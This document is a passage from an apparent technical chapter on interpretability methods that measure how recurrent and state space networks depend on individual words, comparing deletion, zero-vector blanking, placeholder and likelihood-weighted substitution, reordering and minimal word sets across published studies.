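| Step | Intact window | After blanking the step for "cause" | After blanking "cause" everywhere |
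|---|---|---|---|
| the | was, the, cause | was, the, cause | was, the, (zeros) |
| cause | the, cause, of | (zeros), (zeros), (zeros) | the, (zeros), of |
| of | cause, of, marker | cause, of, marker | (zeros), of, marker |

Blanking the step also removes a copy of "the" and a copy of "of", so part of the measured effect comes from words the experimenter did not mean to test.

The remaining copies of a word can affect the final state more than the one that is removed. In the earlier example with inputs 4, 2 and 1, if the network adds up the numbers in each window before updating its state, the 2 enters at all three steps. It contributes 0.5 to the final state from the first step, 1 from the second and 2 from the third, for a total of 3.5. Removing it only from its own step, the second, takes away 1 and leaves 2.5. A trained network also applies different weights to the left, middle and right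 of the window, so the three copies can push the prediction in opposite directions.

To remove a word completely, the experimenter has to change the sentence before building the windows. Blanking the two words "cause of" this way changes four of the ten inputs in the demolition sentence, or eight of the ten with seven-item windows.

Deleting words also creates new windows. Without "cause of", the sentence reads "demolition was the terror", and "the" now stands next to the marker that opens the second noun. This sentence is grammatical but makes a different claim about the two nouns. If the network then stops predicting cause and effect, it may be responding to the missing phrase or to the new wording.

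Quasi-recurrent networks also combine several neighbouring words at each step. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found that scores based on splitting these networks' memory into one term per step performed much worse when the test required the exact word than when it required only the right passage. They thought the scores probably credited the wrong word among those combined at a step.

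### Deletion and blanking in trained networks

Poerner and colleagues also compared deletion, which they call omission, with replacement by zero vectors, which they call occlusion. They scored each word by the fall in the predicted class's score $s_k$, taken before the softmax. They corrupted either the word alone or every run of $N$ neighbouring words that includes it, one run at a time, and averaged the results:

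$$\phi_N(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[s_k(X) - s_k\big(X^{(j)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the intact text and $X^{(j)}$ is the text after corruption of the $j$-th run that contains word $t$.

In one test, Poerner and colleagues used networks that read the words before a verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. A scoring method succeeded if it gave the verb's subject the highest score. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", for example, it should pick "link" rather than "editor". Another test joined ten random sentences from different documents and had a network classify the resulting text. The method succeeded if the top-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. They ran this test on Yelp reviews and on posts from 20 newsgroups. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the GRU first and the LSTM second. The verb column covers only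 correct predictions.

| Corruption | Verb agreement | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 81 / 79 | 79 / 85 | 78 / 54 |
| Zero one word | 91 / 86 | 80 / 74 | 78 / 60 |
| Delete runs of seven | 76 / 66 | 92 / 91 | 79 / 77 |
| Zero runs of seven | 64 / 63 | 92 / 93 | 78 / 74 |

On verb agreement, zeroing single words identifies the subject more often than deleting them. Poerner and colleagues suggest that deletion interferes too much with the syntax and that an all-zero placeholder may be less disruptive. The arithmetic above gives another possible explanation. Deleting any word after the subject moves the subject one step closer to the end. This changes the subject's contribution, and the deleted word's score includes that change. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

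The advantage reverses for runs of seven words, where zeroing does slightly worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, which succeeds 66 per cent of the time. Longer runs also make the scores of neighbouring words more similar, because two neighbours share six of their seven runs. This makes it harder to find one subject but does little harm when any word from the right passage counts. On the Yelp reviews, longer runs help both networks, probably because several words in a review usually express the same opinion.

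For single words in the mixed documents, neither deletion nor zeroing is consistently better. Deletion is much better for the LSTM on Yelp, zeroing is better for the LSTM on newsgroup posts, and the GRU results hardly differ. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, got similar results from both methods when they removed up to three words from film-review sentences. The size of the difference thus depends on the task and the network, and an experimenter can measure it by running both methods.

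The success rates are only a proxy, since a network may rely on something other than the subject. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. A method that picked "few" would fail the test even if the network depended on that word.

### Placeholders, random words and new orders

A placeholder token has its own embedding, so it is an input like any other word. In the simple recurrence, replacing an input $x_k$ with $r$ lowers the final state by $a^{n-k}(x_k - r)$. This change measures the effect of the original word relative to that of its substitute. The next table shows the calculation for the inputs 4, 2 and 1, which give a final state of 3. The substitute values are invented.

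| Change | Inputs | Final state | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in the middle | 4, −1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Random word in the middle | 4, 6, 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Plausible word in the middle | 4, 1.5, 1 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| First two words swapped | 2, 4, 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

If the placeholder is an unknown-word token, the network has learned to process it in the middle of a sentence, because the token stands in for rare words during training. A padding token seldom appears between two words, because it usually fills the space after a short sentence so that all the sentences in a batch have equal length. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses "zero" to mean a padding token, which is number zero in the vocabulary, whereas Poerner and colleagues use it to mean a vector of zeros. The two are the same only if the padding token's embedding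 is all zeros.

Random replacement words bring in evidence of their own, even if they seem more natural than a gap. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested this on an LSTM that predicts the next word. They took words that had already occurred among the previous 50, which the network could predict by repetition, and deleted the earlier occurrences. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the network predicts, by almost 9 per cent. To check whether deletion had done extra harm by breaking the grammar, they also replaced the earlier occurrences with an unknown-word token or with another word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. Perplexity then rose by up to 14 per cent, so the substitutes apparently disrupted prediction more than the gap did.

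Reordering words tests whether the network depends on their order. Every word still enters the network, but at a different distance from the end and with different gate values. Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled or reversed parts of the preceding text. Changing the order within a stretch of 20 words had a negligible effect unless the stretch was among the most recent 20 words. Shuffling all the text before the last 50 words made no difference, but replacing it with random text did. The network therefore used the identity of distant words but not their order. Shuffling alone would have wrongly suggested that the network ignored the distant text.

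Swapping the words in a pattern such as "cause of" can show whether the network responds to the phrase or to the two words separately. If "of cause" gives almost the same probability, the words may matter while their order does not. In Gupta and Schütze's network, however, the swap also changes the windows of neighbouring words, so the result would not depend only on the order of those two words.

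### Averaging over likely words

Since the result depends on the substitute, Kim and colleagues propose averaging over many of them, a method they call input marginalisation. Write $x_{-i}$ for the sentence without its $i$-th word, $\tilde x$ for a possible substitute and $y$ for the class. The probability of the class without the word is then

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde x} p(y \mid \tilde x, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde x \mid x_{-i}).$$

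The first factor comes from running the classifier on the sentence with the substitute in place. The second is the probability of that substitute given the other words. Kim and colleagues take it from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The word's score is the fall in the logarithm of the odds of the class:

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)} \;-\; \log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_{-i})}{1-p(y\mid x_{-i})}.$$

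The network runs the full recurrence separately for each substitute, and only the outputs are averaged, so it never processes an average of word vectors, which would not correspond to any actual word.

In their example, a classifier labels the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. The formula above therefore gives the comma a score of 2.5, although a comma hardly expresses an opinion. Substituting "a" leaves the probability at 0.977, while substituting "not" lowers it to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so including "not" lowers the average probability of a positive label by just 0.001. If the other substitutes left the prediction unchanged, the comma's score would be about 0.07.

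BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so averaging over all of them would require that many runs for every word. Kim and colleagues skip substitutes with a probability below 0.00001, which leaves an average of 791 per word and produces almost identical scores. They applied the method to a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a version of BERT trained to classify reviews. Across 500 examples, the method gave words that people had labelled neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. Harbecke and Alt (2020) independently proposed a similar method, which samples likely substitutes from a language model, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*.

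The scores now depend on the language model as well as the classifier. In one example using the same classifier, the word "film" scored 0.256 with standard BERT but 0.007 with a BERT further trained on film reviews. Kim and colleagues consider the lower score more reasonable because "film" is weak evidence of whether a review is positive. However, the classifier might have learned to rely on "film" anyway.

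In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection. If the other words make a word almost certain, nearly all the weight in the average goes to the original word, so its score is close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Its score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times. Such words are common. On the three datasets they used, BERT correctly guessed 49 to 65 per cent of missing words.

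This is a serious problem for testing "cause of". After "demolition was the cause", the next word is almost certain to be "of", so marginalising "of" alone would give it a score near zero even if the network relied on it heavily. The experimenter would have to replace both words together. Kim and colleagues extend the formula to this case by choosing a substitute for one word, then finding the probability of a substitute for the other given the first. Even then, the method measures what the phrase adds to the information in the rest of the sentence. In "the film was dull and boring", likely substitutes for "boring" include other negative adjectives, so the word could get a low score even if the network responds to it strongly.

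Pham and colleagues also found that the evidence in favour of marginalisation came from a biased test. Kim and colleagues had replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how far the class probability fell. When Pham and colleagues repeated this test on film reviews, marginalisation scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted the words instead, marginalisation scored 0.473 and deletion 0.424. Each method did better when the test corrupted words the same way the method did. On four other measures, they found no evidence that marginalisation was better than deletion. All their classifiers were versions of BERT, so the comparison might turn out differently for recurrent networks. However, the near-zero scores for predictable words follow from the formula and apply to any classifier.

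### Replacements chosen to mislead

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues replaced words in film reviews to make an LSTM misclassify them. They calculated which changes to a word's embedding would most reduce the probability of the current class, then searched the dictionary for a word whose embedding differed from the original's in roughly that direction. By repeating this word by word, they made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews, changing an average of 9 words out of 71.

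A neutral corruption is meant to remove a word's evidence without adding any, whereas adversarial substitutes are chosen to add evidence for the wrong class. For example, Papernot and colleagues changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the LSTM's prediction changed. This shows that the LSTM responds strongly to "Excellent", but not that its original prediction depended on "I".

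## Measuring the effect of one missing word

The simplest corruption test removes a single word. An experimenter can then compare, with and without the word, the final hidden state, the score or probability of a class, or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. These measures can rank the same words in different orders, so a list of important words depends partly on the measure used.

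### The measures and what they cost

Write $X$ for the intact sentence and $X_{\setminus i}$ for the sentence without its $i$-th word. The omission score, which Kádár and colleagues introduced, compares the final hidden states of the two runs, $h$ and $h'$:

$$\text{omission}(i) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the states. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the directions move apart. The score doesn't depend on a class, so it also works for networks that predict something other than a label. But it treats all directions alike, while an output layer is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For example, if removing a word changes the state from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3), the cosine is 0.96 and the omission score is 0.04. A class score that adds the two numbers stays at 0.7,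 but one that subtracts the second from the first goes from −0.1 to 0.1, which reverses a decision based on its sign.

Two other measures use the output directly. They are the fall in the class score and the fall in the class probability:

$$\Delta s = s_k(X) - s_k(X_{\setminus i}), \qquad \Delta p = p_k(X) - p_k(X_{\setminus i}).$$

For the predicted class, $\Delta p$ is the comprehensiveness of a single word. A fourth measure uses the loss on the correct label $y$, which is $L = -\ln p_y$, and divides the change by the original loss:

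$$\frac{L(X_{\setminus i}) - L(X)}{L(X)}.$$

The next table shows how much these measures can differ. It assumes two classes and three sentences. In each sentence, removing one word lowers the correct class's lead in score over the other class by 2.

| Lead before and after | Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Relative change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.04 | 6.2 |
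| 1, −1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| −1, −3 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.3 |

Removing the word changes the probability least in the first sentence, because the softmax is nearly flat when one class is far ahead. The relative change in loss is largest there, however, because the original loss is close to zero.

All four measures need one run on the intact sentence and another for each word, or $n+1$ forward passes for $n$ words. Each pass takes about $n$ steps, so the work grows with the square of the sentence's length. A network that runs only forwards can reuse the states from before the missing word, which saves about half the work.

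Gradients are much cheaper. Multiplying the gradient of the class score with respect to a word's embedding by the embedding itself estimates the effect of reducing the embedding to zero:

$$s_k(X) - s_k(X \text{ with } x_i = 0) \;\approx\; (\nabla_{x_i} s_k)^{\top} x_i .$$

This estimate, called gradient × input, takes one forward and one backward pass to compute for all words. It approximates the effect of blanking a word, not deleting it. Some researchers use the squared length of the gradient alone, which measures how sensitive the score is to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the class.

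The estimate is exact when the score is a linear function of the embedding. In the earlier recurrence that halves its state at each step, the middle input is 2 and its gradient is 0.5, so their product is 1, the same amount that blanking removes. The estimate can be badly wrong where the function flattens out. If the score is $\tanh x$ and $x$ is 3, blanking lowers the score by 0.995, but the gradient is 0.0099, which gives an estimate of 0.03. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add two numbers placed in a longer sequence, and found that gradient × input and blanking both recovered the numbers perfectly. But addition is linear, so the two methods should agree on this kind of task.

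### Nouns and function words in image captions

Kádár and colleagues used omission scores to compare two GRUs that read the same image captions and share word embeddings. The first GRU reads a whole caption and predicts the vector that an image classification network produces for the photograph. The second is a language model that predicts each next word of the caption. The scores come from captions of 5,000 images outside the training set.

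In "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the image GRU's omission scores were high for "baby" and "bed" and slightly raised for "laptop". Kádár and colleagues then searched for the photograph whose vector best matched the model's prediction. The full caption retrieved a baby on a bed with a laptop, but the caption without "baby" retrieved a man lying on a bed. This check is useful alongside the omission score because it shows that removing the word changed the output as well as the hidden state.

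Across all the captions, the image GRU depended mostly on nouns, less on adjectives and even less on verbs, while most function words hardly mattered. The low scores for verbs are surprising, since a caption's verb often describes what is happening in the picture. Kádár and colleagues suggest that predicting images is a poor way to learn what verbs mean. The language model's scores were more even, and it was more sensitive than the image GRU to prepositions, determiners and particles.

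However, the two sets of scores measure slightly different things. The image GRU makes its only prediction from the final state, whereas the language model predicts each word of the caption from an earlier state. The language model's omission scores therefore measure how much a word still influences the final state, not how much it affected the predictions along the way. A determiner could strongly affect the prediction of the next word but have little effect on the state ten words later.

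Kádár and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend only on which word is missing. They fitted regressions that predict a word's omission score from the word itself, its grammatical role and its position in the caption, then checked the predictions on held-out captions. The word alone explained 48 per cent of the variance for the image GRU and 38 per cent for the language model. Adding role and position improved the predictions for both, and position was especially helpful for the language model.

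Part of any such improvement could be an accident of the data, so they repeated the analysis on a network that replaces the image GRU with a sum of word vectors and therefore has no information about word order. Role and position improved the predictions for this network only slightly, so most of the larger improvement for the image GRU probably comes from how it processes a sequence. The regressions leave out the other words in the caption, and those words may explain much of the remaining variance. "Pizza", for example, should matter less in a caption that also mentions a slice and a pizzeria.

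The effect of grammatical role is clearest for individual nouns. The nouns that Kádár and colleagues examined had high scores as the subject of a sentence and low scores as the second of two joined nouns, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". Most also had low scores when they modified another noun, like "clock" in "a clock tower". "Water" was an exception, presumably because a water balloon looks quite different from other balloons. The grammar software often mislabelled "zebra" as a modifier in phrases such as "zebra browsing", so "zebra" seemed to be an exception too. The GRU responded to it there as strongly as to a subject.

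For the language model, words near the end of a caption had larger effects, as expected, since each new word partly overwrites the state. The image GRU also depended on the last word, but it gave extra weight to words at the beginning. Captions tend to name the main object first, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah", so training can favour keeping early words. The task can therefore partly reverse a GRU's preference for recent words.

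### Sentiment words in three networks

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the relative change in loss to score words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, an ordinary LSTM and a plain recurrent network to sort film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The networks labelled 52.6, 50.1 and 45.3 per cent of test sentences correctly, respectively. The table gives the average score of some sentiment words over all the test examples that contain them.

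| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| wonderful | 9.52 | 3.29 | 0.70 |
| worst | 7.74 | 4.70 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to the removal of sentiment words and the plain network is the least. They suggest that gates help the LSTMs concentrate on such words. The ranking doesn't hold for every word. "Hated" scores higher in the plain network than in the LSTM, and "love" scores about the same in both LSTMs. Both LSTMs have gates, so gates can't explain why the bidirectional one is more sensitive.

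The formula that Li and colleagues print cannot have produced these scores. Write $L$ for the loss on the intact sentence and $L'$ for the loss without the word. The printed formula is

$$\frac{L - L'}{L} = 1 - \frac{L'}{L}.$$

Because a loss is never negative, this expression can't exceed 1, yet the reported scores go up to 104, for "masterpiece" in the bidirectional LSTM. It would also give a negative score to every word whose removal makes the prediction worse. Li and colleagues call the quantity a log-likelihood but define it with a minus sign. Dropping that sign doesn't change the score, because it cancels in the division. The terms in the numerator have to be swapped, which makes the score $L'/L - 1$. This has no upper limit and can't fall below −1, which is consistent with the lowest score in their list, −0.90. Chawla, Sahu and Anand (2017) also put the terms in this order when they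 adapted the method in *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network*.

The sign error is harmless once the reader notices it. Dividing by the original loss is a more serious problem, because a confident and correct network has a loss close to zero. Suppose removing "greatest" lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90. The loss rises from 0.010 to 0.105, and the score is 9.5, about the same as the bidirectional LSTM's average. In a less confident network, a fall from 0.60 to 0.41 gives a score of 0.75, about the same as the plain network's average. The probability falls twice as far in the second network, which may well have changed its prediction, but its score is less than a tenth of the first one's. A fall from 0.999 to 0.90 would produce the score of 104 reported for "masterpiece".

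These probabilities are invented, and Li and colleagues do not report the real ones. The LSTMs may still be more sensitive to sentiment words. The fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is indeed the larger of the two when measured by the change in log-odds, which follows the scores before the softmax. But the published numbers depend on the network's confidence as well as the word's effect, and the more accurate networks were probably more confident too. Averaging makes this worse because a few sentences with a tiny original loss can dominate a word's average. A fairer comparison would report the change in class score and match the networks on their original confidence.

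### Words whose removal helps

A negative score means the network predicts the correct label better without the word. "Revelatory" has the lowest score, −0.90, in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which people had labelled negative. Removing the word cut the loss to a tenth of its original value. If the correct label had a probability of 0.10 before, it would have 0.79 after.

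Li and colleagues use these scores to diagnose errors. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", removing "skip" helps the network classify the sentence correctly, because the word usually appears in advice against seeing a film. Removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" or "enjoying" from "i should be enjoying this" also helps. In each case, the network seems to respond to the word's usual sentiment even though the context cancels or reverses it.

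A negative score therefore means that the word moves the network away from the correct answer, not that the network ignores the word or relies on it only weakly. If the network predicted that the "revelatory" sentence was positive, "revelatory" may have been the main reason. An experimenter who wants to know what a prediction depends on should measure the change for the predicted class, which agrees with the change for the correct label only when the network is right. The change for the correct label is more useful for finding the causes of mistakes.

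### Distance from the prediction

The effect of a missing word also depends on how far the word is from the point where the network makes its prediction. Chawla and colleagues tested bidirectional networks that mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They replaced a context word with a random vector and measured how this changed the score of the correct tag at the name. In "Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher", the measured effect of replacing "Minister" was 240 in a plain network, 112 in an LSTM and 200 in a GRU. In a sentence with eleven words between "minister" and the name "Paul Keating", the effects were 0.16, 2.6 and 1.0, respectively.

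These scores are also ratios, so their sizes are hard to compare between networks. Still, the order of the networks reverses with distance, and Chawla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put more and more random words between "chairman" and the name "Josef". The LSTM and the GRU scored higher than the plain network when "chairman" was far away, as one would expect, since their gates can preserve information.

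Khandelwal and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They trained LSTMs on news articles from the Penn Treebank or Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, and tested the effect of shuffling the distant text and of removing it. Perplexity rose by about 1 per cent when the networks were given only the last 150 words of news or the last 250 words of Wikipedia, so they used roughly 200 words of context. The amount varied with the word being predicted. Predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 words and those of frequent words on the last 50, while those of infrequent words depended on more than 200.

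The type of missing word also matters. On the news articles, removing all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent. Removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17 per cent. Removing the function words raised it by about 15 per cent, roughly as much as a random selection. More than 20 words back, only the removal of content words had a sizeable effect.

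Khandelwal and colleagues also tested repeated words that had last occurred further back. The table shows the rise in perplexity on both kinds of word in the news articles.

| Last earlier occurrence of the word | After removing all text beyond 50 words | After removing only the word's earlier occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 words | 3.5% | 9% |
| Only further back | 12% | 2% |

Removing a distant occurrence of the word that the network is about to predict makes little difference, but removing all the text around it as well has a substantial effect. Khandelwal and colleagues infer that the LSTM retains only rough information about the topic of distant text. Many words contribute to a topic, so removing any one of them changes little. A single-word test on a long document can therefore give every distant word a score near zero even though the network depends on those words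 collectively.

All these figures are upper bounds on the value of the missing words, because the networks were never trained on corrupted text. Cutting an LSTM's context to 13 words at test time raised perplexity by 25 per cent, but Khandelwal and colleagues cite an earlier LSTM, trained from the start with 13 words of context, that was only about 8 per cent worse than one with unlimited context. The gap suggests how large the overestimate could be, but it is not an exact measure because the earlier LSTM also differed from the first in other parts of its training.

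### Later work on recurrent language models

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) tested an LSTM's memory by repeating a list of nouns instead of removing words. If the network still has access to the first list, the second should be easier to predict. With 26 words of other text between the lists, the LSTM's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each noun) fell by only 5 per cent, and only if the nouns all belonged to one category, such as birds. Reordering the second list made no difference. These results support the idea that an LSTM retains the topic of earlier text but not the exact words.

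Chien and colleagues tracked how long individual LSTM units respond to earlier text. When they shuffled that text instead of replacing it, they found that the presence of particular words accounted for much of what the units retained, but several units retained information for longer when the text had been coherent. One unit that an earlier study had linked to sentence structure had a timescale of about seven words, longer than that of most units. A small part of the network may therefore preserve some structure even if shuffling has little effect on the network's predictions.

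Transformers also show this insensitivity to distant word order. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) repeated the shuffling test on them and found almost no effect once the shuffled text was more than 50 words away. Yet transformers can retrieve distant words in order when it helps. In Armeni and colleagues' experiment with the transformer GPT-2, surprisal fell to 2 per cent of its original value when a list of ten unrelated nouns was repeated in the same order, compared with 58 per cent in a new order. A shuffling test on ordinary text shows what a network uses to predict that text, which can be much less than it can retain.

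State space models also weight recent input more heavily. Like the simple recurrence, they keep a share of the old state at each step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that an input's influence decays at least exponentially over time in any state space layer whose shares all stay between 0 and 1. This includes Mamba, which recomputes its shares for each input.

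They also measured the consequences by replacing some of the pixels in small images with noise and feeding the images, each 1,024 pixels, to several models one pixel at a time. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. H3 and RWKV are recurrent models in the same broad family as Mamba.

| Model | Intact image | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
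|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

With noise in the last 32 pixels, Mamba does little better than guessing among the ten classes. Those pixels are the bottom row of the image, which seldom shows whether it contains a horse or a ship, so the noise probably lowers accuracy by disrupting Mamba's state just before classification. A large effect near the end of a sequence can therefore come from the disturbance itself and not from the loss of useful evidence, which is a reason to compare a salient word with other words in the same position.

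These studies show when a model loses information but not which information it loses first, as *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) points out. Nor do recent inputs always matter most. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, removed the first $t$ words of a text and compared the model's predictions for the next word, $q$, with its predictions from the full text:

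$$\text{EffRem}(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_{v} \big|\, q(v \mid \text{full text}) - q(v \mid \text{text without its first } t \text{ words}) \,\big| .$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The result, which they call effective remembrance, is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if the predictions have nothing in common. They applied it to a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On sequences four times as long, the model's predictions depended heavily on the first tokens, thousands of steps back. This is consistent with the proof of exponential decay, which concerns small changes to one input of one layer, whereas effective remembrance measures the effect of removing the whole beginning of a text from a model with many layers.

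Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the model's excessive dependence on the first tokens to a fault in its training. It had always started from a state of zeros and stopped after 2,048 tokens, so on longer texts it reached states it had not been trained to handle. They trained it for another 500 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, starting each sequence from the final state of a different one. The excessive dependence then disappeared, and the model predicted long texts better. Before this extra training, removing the opening words changed the predictions greatly, but mainly because it brought the model back to states it could handle.

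## Removing several words, or all but a few

Testing a pattern such as "cause of" requires removing more than one word, and the effect of removing several words together is usually not the sum of their separate effects. For example, the earlier network keeps half of its old state when that state is above 3, and keeps nine tenths when it is lower. With inputs of 4, 2 and 1, its final state is 3. The table compares this network with the simpler one that always keeps half.

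| Blanked words | Fall in the final state, always keeping half | Fall in the final state, keeping more of a low state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the simpler network, the effect of blanking both words is the sum of the separate effects. In the other network, blanking either word lowers the state, so the network keeps more of what remains, which offsets most of the loss. Blanking both words leaves nothing to offset the loss, and the state falls by five times the sum of the separate effects.

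The softmax has a similar effect even when the words' contributions to the class scores add up. Suppose one of two classes leads the other by 4, and each of two words contributes 3 to that lead. Removing either word alone lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, a fall of 0.25. Removing both lowers it to 0.12, a fall of 0.86.

Single-word effects can also add up to too much. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate both errors with two small functions of four words, where $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing:

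$$f_{\text{or}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{and}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4).$$

The first function requires only one word from each pair, while the second requires both. Each function equals 1 when all four words are present. Removing any single word doesn't change the first function, so its four single-word effects add up to 0. In the second function, the effects are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 2, twice the drop from removing all four words.

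Synonyms tend to behave like the first function, as "dull" and "boring" did in the earlier review. A fixed phrase may behave like the second function if the network responds only to the whole phrase.

Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, removed nouns and verbs from short arithmetic problems that a recurrent network turns into equations. On the MaWPS dataset, removing all the nouns lowered accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, removing all the verbs lowered it by 5.1, and removing both lowered it by 30.4, well above the 20.9-point sum of the separate losses. Nouns and verbs apparently stood in for each other to some extent. On the ASDiv-A dataset, removing both lowered accuracy by 19.7 points, close to the sum of 18.9.

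Trying every combination of words would reveal all such interactions, but a sentence of 20 words has more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore search for one small set of words that matters, remove words in order of their scores, or remove the least important words until the prediction changes.

### The smallest set that changes the label

Besides scoring single words, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Write $D$ for the removed words, $|D|$ for their number and $\hat y(X)$ for the label the network gives to text $X$. The problem is

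$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(X_{\setminus D}) \neq \hat y(X).$$

Because an exact search takes too long, they train a second network, called a policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy goes through the text and decides for each word whether to remove it ($z_t = 1$) or keep it ($z_t = 0$), using the classifier's own representation of the word. The classifier itself does not change. After each text, the policy receives the reward

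$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(X_{\setminus D}) \neq \hat y(X)\big] \;-\; \gamma \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| ,$$

and training makes decisions more likely if they earn more than expected. The first term is 0 if the label stays the same. If the label changes, the term is 0.5 for two removed words and 0.1 for ten. The second term counts how often the policy switches between keeping and removing within a sentence, so it favours whole phrases. Removing three neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence takes two switches, while removing three separate ones takes six.

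The reward strongly favours removing one word over two, but it differs little between long sets. Going from 30 removed words to 25 raises the first term only from 0.033 to 0.040. The policy may therefore remove far more words than necessary when the label is hard to change.

Li and colleagues applied this method to hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which average about 120 words and come with ratings from 1 to 5 for separate aspects of the hotel. For each of four aspects (service, location, rooms and value), they selected the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the other ratings. They then trained a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to weigh words and sentences, to predict the rating from the text.

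Li and colleagues print four reviews with the removed words marked. The policy mostly removes phrases about the relevant aspect. For the LSTM, it has to remove more words than for the memory network and sometimes removes passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

The LSTM's low accuracy may explain this. It predicted the rooms rating correctly for 29.8 per cent of reviews and the service rating for 37.5 per cent. A simple classifier that only uses which words occur reached 42.0 and 40.1 per cent, and it also beat the LSTM on the other two aspects. The LSTM may be unable to tell the aspects apart and so base its rooms rating on the general tone of the review. If so, removing passages about the staff would be correct, even though it looks like a mistake to a reader. The policy may also have learned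 its task less well for the LSTM, but four reviews are too few to tell.

The size of the set also depends on how close the top two labels were in the original prediction. If ratings of 4 and 3 were almost tied, removing one mildly positive word may be enough to change the label from 4 to 3. A small set can therefore mean either that the evidence is concentrated in a few words or that the network was undecided.

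### Sets that are enough on their own

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, point out that searching for a large drop in the output can produce artificial inputs that are hard to interpret. They look instead for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of words that keeps the output above a chosen threshold when all the other words are masked. They mask a word by replacing its vector with the average word vector, because using zeros affected the predictions more.

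Their procedure masks one word at a time, choosing the word whose loss lowers the output least, until no words are left. It then restores words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form the first subset. The procedure masks them, repeats the search on the remaining words, and stops when those words can no longer bring the output to the threshold. It masks every word before restoring any because the output can fall below the threshold and later rise above it again.

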